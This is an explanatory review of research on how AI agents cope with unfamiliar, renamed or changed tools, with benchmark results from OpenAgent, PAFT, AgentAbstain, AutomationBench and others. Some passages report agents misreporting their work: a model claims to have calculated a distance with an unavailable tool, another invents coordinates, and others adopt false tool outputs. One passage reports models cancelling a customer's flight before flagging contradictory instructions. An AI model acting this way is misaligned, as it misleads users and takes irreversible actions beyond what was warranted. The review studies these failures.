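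The choice of tests also makes the result look better. One of the four tests was the Postgres database part of MCP-Mark, a benchmark that uses several real services through MCP, and the model improved more on that part than on any other. Across all of MCP-Mark, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 2.4% to 8.9%. On the tasks in Notion, a note-taking service, it went from zero to 3.6%. A 14-billion-parameter version reached 13.3% overall. Part of that came from a loop in which another agent identified where the model failed and generated more tasks of that kind. Two rounds of this raised the model's Postgres score from 29.5% to 38.1%.

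### Randomised tool definitions

A model trained on thousands of tools may still infer what a tool does from its name and ignore its description. To prevent this in AdaReasoner's training, Song and colleagues replaced the names of tools and parameters with random strings, so that `GetWeather` might become `Func_X7a2`. They also had another model reword the descriptions without changing their meaning. The description was then the only reliable guide to what a tool did.

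Their main test of transfer used VSP, a set of visual planning problems that includes the navigation and verification problems described above. The 7-billion-parameter model initially scored 28.09. SFT followed by RL with ordinary tool definitions left the score at 28.00. Randomising the definitions during SFT raised it to 47.27, and randomising them in both stages raised it to 78.91.

The rise from 28 to 79 is weaker evidence of general tool learning than it appears, because the task was unseen only in a limited sense. The example transcripts came entirely from jigsaw puzzles, but the RL stage included VSP problems, so the model had practised the task without seeing a demonstration of it. The tools in the test had new definitions but the same functions as before. The model had learned to handle the equivalent of `book_container` being renamed `reserve_box` in the freight example, but it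 had not met a tool that does something new.

The comparison between 28.00 and 78.91 is still informative, because both models trained on VSP during RL and differed in whether they were trained on random definitions. Randomising also takes little extra work, since it needs no new tools or tasks. But the gain varied a lot between tasks. On a test of using websites, the model trained with full randomisation scored 70.93, up from 67.48 before training.

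### Learning by trial

Some facts about a tool aren't in its documentation. The freight agent learned the three-day rule from an error message, and a more cautious agent might have tried the tool out first. ToolMaster, the method in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, trains a model to run such trials. In a trial phase, the model makes test calls to find out what each tool returns and which arguments it accepts. Then, in an execution phase, it solves the task with those results in its input. The model first learns to imitate about 1,500 transcripts from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, then practises with RL on 800 more requests. The reward depends on the format and the final answer, so there is no penalty for making more test calls.

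The researchers held out two benchmarks: TMDB, which uses a film database, and ToolHop, which needs several tools in sequence.

| Model and training | TMDB | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 69.00 | 16.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation of successful transcripts | 65.00 | 27.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ToolMaster | 86.00 | 37.38 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 79.00 | 38.59 |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation of successful transcripts | 70.00 | 43.71 |
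| Qwen3-8B, ToolMaster | 82.00 | 45.03 |

Imitation alone made both models worse on the film database, which fits the GenTool finding that narrow examples can do harm. ToolMaster improved both models on both benchmarks. Its average gain was 18.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B but only 4.7 for Qwen3-8B, a newer model that was much better to begin with.

Trials are also harder with tools that change something, because a test call to `book_container` books a container. An agent can experiment freely with tools that only read data, such as a film lookup, but for the others the company would have to provide a test copy of the system. Big software vendors often do, but a freight company with its own booking system may not have one.

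### Domain or function

Trials also use up an agent's limited number of steps, so it helps to try plausible tools first. *Toolcompass* looks at why models trained with ordinary RL often don't. GRPO gives every step of a successful attempt the same credit, so pointless calls become more likely along with useful ones. Rewarding a model for matching a reference transcript reduced the number of calls, but the model then completed fewer tasks in apps it hadn't seen, because it had stopped exploring.

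The researchers also examined the model's internal representation of each call, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. After GRPO training, calls to the same app lay close together even when they did different things. Calls that did the same thing in different apps, such as searching for a product on Amazon and for a song on Spotify, lay far apart. So the model had grouped tools by domain, and what it had learned about searching in one app helped little in the next. If larger models do the same, an agent with plenty of practice in software for managing shipments could still be clumsy with a new system, even one whose functions are familiar.

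Their fix changes the grouping during training. A person or program first labels each training tool with its function, such as "search". The method scales each call's representation to length 1, giving a vector $\mathbf{z}$, and keeps an average direction $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ for each function $k$. The probability that a call belongs to function $k$ is

$$p(k \mid \mathbf{z}) = \frac{\exp(\boldsymbol{\mu}_k^{\top}\mathbf{z}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\boldsymbol{\mu}_j^{\top}\mathbf{z}/\tau)}$$

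where a smaller $\tau$ demands tighter groups. Training raises this probability for the correct function, which pulls calls with the same function towards one direction whatever app they come from. A second term pushes different functions apart. The unseen tools need no labels, and the extra machinery disappears after training.

The test used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, some of which the researchers held out:

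| | Tasks with seen apps | Tasks that need held-out apps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, GRPO | 58.33 | 56.83 |
| 4 billion parameters, with Toolcompass | 70.63 | 64.75 |
| 9 billion parameters, GRPO | 70.83 | 61.15 |
| 9 billion parameters, with Toolcompass | 78.17 | 70.02 |

Both models made solid gains on tasks with held-out apps, about 8 points for the smaller and 9 for the larger. On tasks with seen apps they gained 12 and 7 points, so the smaller model improved more with familiar tools than with unfamiliar ones. Grouping by function seems to make these models better at using tools generally, but it's less clear that it closes the gap between seen and unseen ones.

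### A bound on the error with unseen tools

The idea that a model transfers what it knows from similar tools has a mathematical form. Huang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tools as Continuous Flow for Evolving Agentic Reasoning*, represent each tool $t$ by an embedding $e_t$, a point whose position depends on the tool's description and constraints. Tools with similar documentation lie close together. They prove that

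$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Err}_{\text{unseen}}] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{Err}_{\text{proxy}}] + C\,(\delta_{\text{shift}} + \epsilon_{\text{cover}})$$

The left side is the expected error on unseen tools. On the right, $\text{Err}_{\text{proxy}}$ is the error on each unseen tool's nearest neighbour among the training tools, so a model that handles the neighbour badly has no guarantee of low error on the new tool. The distance $\delta_{\text{shift}}$ is the largest distance from any unseen tool to the region that the training tools occupy. The gap $\epsilon_{\text{cover}}$ is the largest distance from any point inside that region to the nearest training tool, so it is small when training tools fill the region densely. $C$ converts these distances into error.

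The proof needs one smoothness assumption, called a Lipschitz condition: swapping one tool for another a distance $d$ away changes the error by at most $C \times d$. Any unseen tool is within $\delta_{\text{shift}}$ of some point in the training region, and that point is within $\epsilon_{\text{cover}}$ of a training tool, so by the triangle inequality the unseen tool is at most $\delta_{\text{shift}} + \epsilon_{\text{cover}}$ from a training tool.

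Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Suppose a model fails on 10% of tasks with the nearest training tools, $C$ is 0.4 and the coverage gap is 0.25. Another carrier's booking API might lie just outside the training region, at a distance of 0.1:

$$0.10 + 0.4 \times (0.1 + 0.25) = 0.24$$

So the model should fail at most 24% of the time. A tool for contesting a port's late-collection charges, at a distance of 1.5, has a limit of $0.10 + 0.4 \times 1.75 = 0.80$. At a distance of 2.5, the limit is 1.20, which is no guarantee because a failure rate can't exceed 100%.

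The guarantee can be weak for long-tail tools. A tool that one company wrote for its own unusual process is likely to be far from anything in the training data, so $\delta_{\text{shift}}$ is large. Training on more tools of the usual kinds would shrink $\epsilon_{\text{cover}}$ but not $\delta_{\text{shift}}$. Developers would have to train on tools from the region the training data misses, and they generally can't see which private tools are there. A rare tool with an ordinary function is less of a problem. For example, the description of a tool that searches a warehouse's stock may place it close to many other search tools.

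The bound is an upper limit on error, so a model may do far better than it implies. The bound may also fail, because the smoothness assumption can be wrong. Two booking tools can have nearly identical documentation, and so be very close together, while one of them rejects any date less than three days ahead. Lv and colleagues' redefined multiplication tool poses a similar problem if its description doesn't mention the change. In both cases, the distance is tiny but the error is large. GenTool's results don't fully fit this account either. Its accuracy on unseen tools rose from 82% to 98% as the number of related training examples grew, then fell to about 84% beyond roughly 2,000 examples. He and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to superficial similarities.

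Huang and colleagues describe their results as sufficient conditions, not universal guarantees. Their system, FlowAgent, plans all its remaining tool calls and replans after each result. With 599 tools held out of training, it chose correctly 78% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model and 76% with a 3-billion-parameter one. On the main test, where not all the tools were new, the larger model scored about the same, 77.45%, compared with 67.14% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. But a crude rule that made the most common choice for each type of situation scored 76.43% on that test, so choosing the right tool there didn't take much understanding. The experiment doesn't show that errors grow with distance as the bound allows.

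### Small models and frontier models

Apart from Beam, every model these researchers trained had 14 billion parameters or fewer. There is reason to expect smaller gains in the frontier models that companies would use. ToolMaster helped the stronger of two similar-sized models much less, and a frontier model may have had far more practice with tools before anyone applies one of these methods. The grouping by domain could also fade with more varied training. But Toolcompass's gain on held-out apps and *Agent-World*'s gain on MCP-Mark were both slightly larger for the bigger of each paper's two models.

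Larger models also seem to get more out of documentation alone. Song and colleagues gave several models AdaReasoner's tool descriptions without any training on the tools. On VSP, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 2.4 points, the 72-billion-parameter version by 5.9, and OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15.7, to 71.36. The small model needed the randomised practice to overtake GPT-5. These gains may not all come from using the tools, because GPT-5 also improved by 4.4 points on the jigsaw puzzles when it had the tools, without calling any of them.

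## What goes wrong when tools differ from those seen in training?

Varied tool sets and random names are remedies for models that rely on a tool's name and ignore its description. Lv and colleagues measured how bad the problem gets without such remedies. They trained a model on a fixed set of tools using ordinary methods, then altered the tools at test time, a setting they call OpenAgent.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. Its 12 tools looked up places in Beijing. One turned a place's name into coordinates, another turned coordinates into a phone number, and a third turned a phone number into a name. The rest gave districts, categories, distances and ticket prices. Random strings replaced the real names and phone numbers, so the model couldn't answer from memory. Each question took one to six tool calls. One copy learned by SFT for 800 steps and another by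 RL for 280 steps. In RL, 80% of the reward was for a correct answer and 20% for the right format. There were 6,050 training samples and 880 test questions about places not in the training set.

The tests fall into four tiers: perception (reading requests, names and descriptions), interaction (reacting to what tools return), reasoning (following new rules and new orders of calls) and internalisation (refusing impossible tasks and moving to a new domain). This table gives the percentage of test questions each version answered correctly. Where the researchers altered one tool at a time, the figure is an average over those tools.

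| Change at test time | No extra training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Tool renamed with a synonym | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Tool name replaced by a random label | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar name, but the description rules the tool out | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| New pricing rule | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Lookups run in the opposite direction | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
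| Error message recommends another tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Medical registration instead of places | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Many of the 880 questions don't need the altered tool, so the losses on those that do are larger than the averages across all 880.

### Names, rules and the order of calls

Swapping in a synonym did little harm on average, but a smaller edit could do more. When `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, the SFT model's accuracy fell to 66.9%, while the RL model's stayed at 90.9%. In one transcript of this kind of failure, the SFT model called a tool by its old name, got an error because no such tool was registered, and then made up a pair of coordinates to carry on.

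A harsher test keeps a familiar tool name in the list but changes the description to give that tool a different function, and adds a new tool to do the old job. In one case, the description of `search_map_coordinates` said that it always returned the position of the Eiffel Tower, as a connection test. A trained model still called it and presented the result as the location of the place the user had asked about. In the test with the adult-price tool, the SFT model's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 40.8%, and about 23% of its calls went to the tool whose description ruled out that use, compared with about 5% for the RL model. Lv and colleagues call this dependence on names "symbolic anchoring".

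In the pricing test, the tools that calculated discounted ticket prices used a new multiplier, which their descriptions stated. The RL model's score did not drop, but the SFT model's fell by almost 10 points. In one transcript, the SFT model quoted the new rule correctly but didn't follow it. The discounted price was 18.8 and the new multiplier was 0.1, so the original price was 188. The model answered 94, which is what the child-ticket multiplier from training (0.2) would give.

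Both models did poorly when the test reversed the lookups. In training, one tool took a phone number and returned the place's name. The test replaced it with a tool that returned the phone number for a given name, so the models had to work out new sequences of calls. The documentation gave the new order, but both models often acted as if the old one still applied, and the RL model's accuracy fell by more than half. A freight agent that had always requested a quote before booking would face a similar problem with a carrier that issues quotes only for existing bookings.

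### Error messages and impossible tasks

The freight agent recovered from a rejected date because it read the error message. The SFT model mostly didn't do this. In one test, the distance tool returned a message that its `mode` setting now had to be 3. The RL model sent the call again with 3, while the SFT model wrote a confused explanation of what mode 3 might mean and then looked up a phone number.

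Lv and colleagues score this behaviour from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model changes course immediately. When an error message gave a new value for a setting, the RL model scored between 0.86 and 1.00, depending on the tool, and the SFT model scored between 0.00 and 0.04. The model without extra training answered far fewer questions correctly but scored between 0.65 and 1.00, so supervised fine-tuning seems to have removed the model's existing ability to respond to corrections.

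SFT also made correct refusals rarer. In some tests, a necessary tool failed permanently and no other tool could replace it, so the right response was to say that the task was impossible. The untrained model did so 12.2% of the time and the SFT model 0.2%. When told that the distance tool was unavailable, the SFT model reported that it had calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres. When a question omitted the place name and read only "What is the adname for?", it answered "adname" without calling a tool.

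The RL model instead often wrote that the tool was unavailable, then proposed to "assume" a distance of about 10,000 metres and gave that as its answer. In other runs it refused.

### Why reinforcement learning held up better

The transcripts used for SFT contained only successful calls, so a model trained to imitate them can predict the next step without making much use of what the last call returned, because the result always confirms the plan. During RL, some calls failed, and a model that ignored a failure tended to get the answer wrong and lose the reward. Lv and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and it fits the pattern well. It also fits the cases where RL failed. Every training question had an answer, so the reward never favoured refusing, and a guess could only help.

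This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, though, because only one model's training included errors. Lv and colleagues say that robustness declines as training continues, but their detailed results only partly support this. On the forbidden adult-price tool, the RL model kept 82% of its ordinary accuracy after 40 steps and 70% after 280. The SFT model kept 32% after 200 steps and 50% after 800, so its robustness fell early and then partly recovered.

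The tools were simulated, so these results might not hold for real ones. To check, the researchers replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from the map company Amap. They saw the same patterns after retraining both models.

### Training on examples that go wrong

If clean transcripts are the problem, adding messy ones should help. Perturbation-augmented fine-tuning (PAFT) is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with about 30% of the data altered in one of three ways. Some transcripts get an unexpected reply in the middle, such as a notice that a value is out of date, followed by a corrected call. Others get a fatal error, followed by a refusal. A third group has reworded tool names and descriptions.

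Lv and colleagues report results for what they call the hardest test in each tier. The first three columns show the change in accuracy as a percentage of the model's accuracy with unaltered tools, so −50.4% is the fall from 82.3 to 40.8 described above. The last column shows how often the model refused impossible tasks.

| Training data (800 steps) | Perception | Interaction | Reasoning | Refusals |
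|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | −29.8% | −8.5% | −8.5% | 12.2% |
| Clean transcripts | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| All three alterations | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |
| Unexpected replies only | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |

This large improvement came without any RL, so the clean data seems to be the main cause of the problem, more than imitation itself. The model also kept most of its accuracy on the other tests, so its 99.6% refusal rate doesn't come from refusing everything.

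Two of the columns don't match the paper's detailed results. The paper labels the reasoning test as the one with reversed lookups, but the detailed results give a fall of 51.8% for reversed lookups. The 28.0% in the reasoning column matches the result for the move to medical registration. So it isn't clear that PAFT helps much with reversed lookups, which were the worst problem for both training methods. The interaction figure of 45.3% is higher than the detailed results for redirected calls, which range from 21% to 41% depending on the tool.

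The last three rows may matter most for unseen tools. Training models to recover from errors did almost nothing to improve their refusals, and training them to refuse did fairly little to improve other skills. The test changes were also of the same general kinds as the training alterations, although the researchers didn't use the specific test variations to generate those alterations. Developers can evidently prepare a model for the kinds of changes they anticipate, but the results are less encouraging for other kinds.

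In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found somewhat more transfer. They used RL to train a 3-billion-parameter model on altered requests and tool listings, but with no failures during execution. Compared with a model trained on clean data, it still closed about 27% of the accuracy gap that such failures cause.

### A tool that the model never chose

*WeaveAgent* (Pang, 2026) reports a more extreme failure. The agent answers vague questions about very large satellite images and can pass a question to a specialised image-analysis tool. Its 2-billion-parameter model made no tool calls before training. Pang trained it on 870 examples of tool use covering just two tools, a detector and a program that outlines objects.

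The trained agent made the right call on 323 of 400 test questions that needed a tool. Of these, 62 needed a second detector that Pang had listed in the agent's catalogue, with its schema, but never used in training. The agent never chose it. The version trained with RL called the familiar detector on 48 of those questions, called the outlining tool on 3, and made no call on 11. Two other trained versions also scored zero on the 62 questions.

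Pang concludes that registering a tool isn't enough and that a model also needs exposure to it. This is too strong as a general rule, because AdaReasoner's 7-billion-parameter model called a route-finding tool it had never practised with. A model trained with only two tools has little reason to learn to read a tool catalogue, since it can learn to tell two kinds of question apart instead. The questions were also deliberately vague and the two detectors do similar jobs, so some of the 48 calls may have been reasonable choices that were scored as wrong.

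### Do frontier models depend on familiar tools?

Frontier models are trained on far more than 12 tools, so they are unlikely to ignore descriptions as badly as the SFT model did. But even a leading lab's models can still default to familiar tools. Mavrin (*In harmony with gpt-oss*, 2026) examined public logs of the larger of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models working on coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The logs contained 860 calls to `apply_patch`, a file-editing tool that the harness had never defined. OpenAI had reported a score of 62.4% on this benchmark, but the public leaderboard showed 26%.

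Mavrin then worked out which tools the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, seemed to have been trained to use. With those tools and the message format used in its training, the model scored 60.4%, close to OpenAI's published 60.7%. Mavrin changed the tools and the format together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. A company that connects its own tools to a model shouldn't assume it will get the published score, because the developer may have measured that score with the tools the model uses best.

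Models also make mistakes because they remember older versions of a tool. *LibEvoBench* (2026) asked models to write calls to functions in programming libraries such as PyTorch, and they did worse on functions that had changed between releases. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap between stable and changed functions. Adding a description of the function raised every model's score by 10 to 20 points.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to OpenAgent for 2026 models. It used Claude Opus 4.5 to revise the code of 123 real MCP servers with 1,272 tools as a developer might, by adding tools, merging them, changing parameters or rewriting descriptions. The revisions were supposed to keep the original functions working. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and with the versions produced after three and five rounds of revision. Another model graded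 how well they fulfilled each task from 1 to 10.

| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |

These losses are much smaller than the SFT model's, and they have a different cause. Malformed calls and wrong choices of tool didn't increase significantly, but errors in planning and in interpreting results rose by about a third. In one task, the revised description of a train-ticket tool included a note that users could look up station codes first. The agent did so, then searched only two stations instead of both entire cities, and its score dropped from 10 to 5.

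This probably doesn't measure adaptation to change. The models started fresh with each version, and nothing indicates that they had trained on the originals, so the revised servers may simply have been harder to use. Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points on average, and removing one lowered them by only 0.13. The researchers also tested real past versions of 50 servers, and GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with the older ones. The model therefore did better after the real changes than before them, though the researchers take this as confirmation.

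*MCPEvol-Bench* reports that, across the release histories of 515 servers, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and dropped another 22.1%. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on clean transcripts from one industry's software is doing roughly what Lv and colleagues did with their SFT model. If half of that software's tools then change, the specialised model could be more fragile than a general one. The vendor can avoid this by mixing altered examples into the training data, or by keeping the model general and specialising the harness instead.

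### Wrong descriptions and wrong results

All the remedies so far teach a model to rely on a tool's description rather than its name, which doesn't help if the description is wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models, nearly all open ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's o4-mini. Typing errors and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5%, but misleading entries in the tool list lowered it by roughly 40%. For example, the right tool might have a misleading description while a similar but wrong tool had a name ending in `_Fast`. Larger models weren't reliably better. The newest frontier models may be, but they weren't tested.

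A tool with a good description can also return a false result. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with plausible but incorrect output from a web search, a code runner and a second AI agent. The models adopted the false result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. Sometimes a model questioned the result in its reasoning, or even stated the correct answer there, before giving the wrong one. Prompting the models to verify results reduced the problem and did little harm when the results were right.

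### Knowing when to stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether stronger models still attempt impossible tasks. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, in which one task is feasible and the other has a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always refusing scores zero. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%.

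The two kinds of task most like OpenAgent's were among the easier ones. When the change removed a necessary tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.7% of pairs right and Opus 4.7 got 80.0%. Whenever Opus 4.7 completed the feasible task in such a pair, it also declined the impossible one. When a tool failed partway through, GPT-5.5 did best with 76.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.2%. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when a needed tool was missing, so recent models may have improved at handling missing tools.

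Models did much worse when two sources contradicted each other, averaging 28%. In 74% of the failures where the problem appeared only during the task, the agent had already received the decisive information and went ahead anyway. Similarly, OpenAgent's RL model acknowledged that a tool was unavailable and then estimated a distance. The consequences can be worse when the tools change something. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory.

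Greater ability doesn't seem to fix this by itself. Within each model, completing a feasible task was almost unrelated to correctly abstaining from the impossible version of that task (average correlation −0.10). Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly because they got better at abstaining, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but abstained less reliably. PAFT's jump from 0.2% to 99.6% suggests that developers can change this behaviour quickly when they train for it, at least for failures as obvious as a missing tool.

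## How well do current models handle real, unfamiliar sets of tools?

By November 2026, the best models completed about half the tasks in AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can find the right APIs for office work by themselves. In April, *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) had reported that even the best frontier models scored below 10%. Strong models get roughly 45 to 60% on several other broad tests of tool use, though some of those scores come from models that newer ones have replaced. Few of the tools in these tests are truly unfamiliar, and scores can fall when an agent has to choose from a long list of tools.

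### Finding the right API

Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, which connects business apps to each other, and based their tasks on work that its customers automate. The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources, and a single one can involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a chat service. In an invented example, a customer accepts a quote by email. The agent has to find the deal, check the company's discount policy, mark the deal as won and tell the right account manager, without confusing the customer with another whose name is nearly the same.

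According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent gets only two tools. One searches the API schemas by keyword and returns the five best matches. The other sends whatever request the agent writes. The apps are simulations, but they copy the real APIs' schemas, required fields, error codes and way of splitting long lists into pages. An agent can take up to 50 steps but rarely needs them all. At the end, a program scores the agent on whether the right data is in the right systems, regardless of its final message.

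OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* give scores for eight models released since:

| Model | AutomationBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 51.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 53.9% |

Some of this improvement could come from practice on similar tasks. Zapier has published 600 of them and uses a separate private set for its official leaderboard, according to EvalScope's *AutomationBench*. The private set prevents a model from scoring well by memorising answers, but a developer can still train a model on the public tasks to improve it at similar work in the same apps.

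Learning how an unfamiliar system behaves may no longer be the main difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, up from 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra failed more than half of the AutomationBench tasks. A player can experiment in a game and restart after a mistake, whereas a customer database will usually accept a discount that breaks company policy without returning an error. This suggests that many of the remaining failures involve business rules and confusing records more than API syntax, although the overall scores aren't enough to confirm this.

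### Other tests of tool use

*OmniaBench* (2026), from teams at Huawei Cloud and Peking University, covers far more fields. The teams listed 354 narrow domains from app stores, product documents and industry sources. They generated small Python environments for these domains, averaging about 65 tools each for looking up and changing records. By their count, τ²-bench has about 13 tools per domain. Some tasks state everything at the start, and others require the agent to talk to a simulated user. Code checks the result where it can, and a written rubric covers the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 58.54% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.14%.

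*OmniaBench* builds some of its tasks by sampling a chain of tools that depend on each other, then writing a request that the chain would satisfy. *Agent-World* generated training tasks in much the same way. So although the tools in *OmniaBench* are new, a model that has trained on thousands of such environments might find the benchmark easier than real office work, where nobody designs requests to match the available tools.

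Toolathlon tests agents on real applications. Its website, *The Tool Decathlon*, lists 108 tasks, 32 applications and 604 tools, from Google Calendar and Notion to the online-shop software WooCommerce and Google's data warehouse BigQuery. Requests are short and vague, as people's requests often are, so the agent has to work out what the user wants before planning. A task takes about 20 turns on average, and a script written for that task checks the result. GPT-5.4 led with 54.6% in March 2026. *Toolathlon* (2025) argues that rival tests, including MCPMark, are less realistic, partly because some of them use a language model as the judge.

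*MCP-Atlas* (2026) describes 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools on 36 real MCP servers. Each task needs three to six calls across several servers, and the request never names the tools. One task, for example, requires financial data, a web search and some arithmetic. Scale AI, which made the test, splits each correct answer into separate claims, and a language model is again the judge, giving a response 1, 0.5 or 0 points for each claim. A response passes if enough of it is right. Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas* reports that GPT-4o scored 7.2%, GPT-5 scored 44.5% at the test's launch, and Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 62.3%. Opus 4.5 is now several versions old, so current models can probably do much better.

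These percentages aren't comparable because MCP Atlas grades an answer, while AutomationBench grades the state of several databases, where one wrong field can fail the whole task. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the tasks but got 77.4% on a separate score, which suggests that many of its failures were near misses. The value of a near miss depends on the job. A mostly correct market analysis may still save a person hours, but an error in a container booking can send the container to the wrong port.

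### Corrections and uncertain replies

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with downloadable weights on 24 invented tasks, such as rebooking a disrupted rail trip, matching invoices to purchase orders and fixing a software bug. The best two models each completed 22 tasks, and three completed none. These results come from one attempt per model at each task, so small differences between models mean little.

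Changing the same tasks gave more useful results. In one version, the agent started with an outdated piece of information and received an explicit correction the first time it used that information. Across 360 pairs of model and task, 52 successes became failures and 20 failures became successes. The 20 improvements suggest that chance caused some changes in both directions, but the corrections seemed to do some harm overall.

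In another version, the first attempt to change something returned an unclear status, and the change had gone through half the time. If `book_container` returned such a message, the agent should first look up the booking, because retrying without checking could book two containers and doing nothing could leave the customer with none.

| What happened to the change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary clear reply | 70 of 180 |
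| Unclear reply, change had gone through | 67 of 180 |
| Unclear reply, change had not gone through | 14 of 180 |

An agent that assumes success would produce this pattern, since the assumption does no harm when it is true. The logs also fit this explanation. In 235 of the 310 runs with an unclear reply, the agent neither looked up the result successfully nor completed a related retry. Frontier models may be more careful, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test any closed ones.

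### How unfamiliar are these tools?

Most of these tests measure a mix of skill with new tools and knowledge of well-known ones. The applications in Toolathlon are popular products with public manuals, many of which were probably in the models' training data. The same applies to the simulated apps in AutomationBench, which copy real APIs. The tools in *OmniaBench* and *AGIBenchmark* are newly written, but many have ordinary functions, such as searching for orders or updating a ticket. In terms of the four degrees of novelty, these tools have new names and schemas more often than new functions.

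None of these tests uses the private tools that companies build for themselves. Zapier's *Introducing AutomationBench* reports more than 9,000 public app integrations on its platform and more than 140,000 private ones that businesses built for their internal systems, or over 15 private integrations for every public one. Many of the private ones may be close copies of each other or barely used, so the ratio doesn't measure how much work they do. But a general agent that handled every public integration perfectly would still encounter unfamiliar systems at many companies.

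*Toolathlon*'s 54.6% and AutomationBench's 53.9% could therefore overestimate how well models handle long-tail tools. They could also underestimate how well models would do at an ordinary company, which may need only one or two of its own tools at a time and may give much clearer instructions than the tests do.

### Choosing among many tools

A general agent has to be ready for any request, so it may have hundreds of tools available when it needs only three. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, measured how much the extra tools hurt performance. Their test, General AgentBench, combines 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks of web search, coding, mathematical reasoning and tool use. Ten models attempted each task with only the tools from its own benchmark, and again with the tools from all seven in a single list. Every tool in the combined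 list worked in every task, so an agent could waste time running code on a question that only needed a web search.

Most of the models lost between 10 and 30% of their score, in relative terms, when they had all the tools. This table gives the average scores for six of them, with the change on one of the seven benchmarks, MCP-Bench, in the last column:

| Model | Benchmark's own tools | All tools | Relative change | Change on MCP-Bench |
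|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 47.1 | −22.7% | −38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4 | 45.0 | −7.0% | −24.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7 | 39.1 | −16.3% | −16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4 | 32.4 | −27.2% | −17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 30.5 | −31.2% | −18.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9 | 37.0 | −9.5% | −3.4% |

Li and colleagues single out Sonnet 4.5 as robust and call it the strongest model overall, but by their own averages GPT-5 was still slightly ahead with all the tools. Sonnet's 7% loss also averages quite different results. It lost 24.1% on MCP-Bench, which tests the use of tools from MCP servers, and gained 26.4% and 42.6% on the two search benchmarks.

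The gains came from using tools meant for other fields. In one example, an agent had to find details of a language model that classifies the sentiment of text. With only a web search, it rewrote its query over six turns and learned little more than the model's name and type. When it had all the tools, it found one that searched Hugging Face, a site that hosts such models, and got the full record. A specialised search agent wouldn't have had that tool, so a large toolset can partly make up for the confusion it causes.

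The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tools. In the combined setting, the agent also received one set of instructions covering all the domains, so some of the loss could come from longer and less relevant instructions. Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Pro's coding scores didn't change, but its mathematical reasoning score fell from 61.3 to 24.0.

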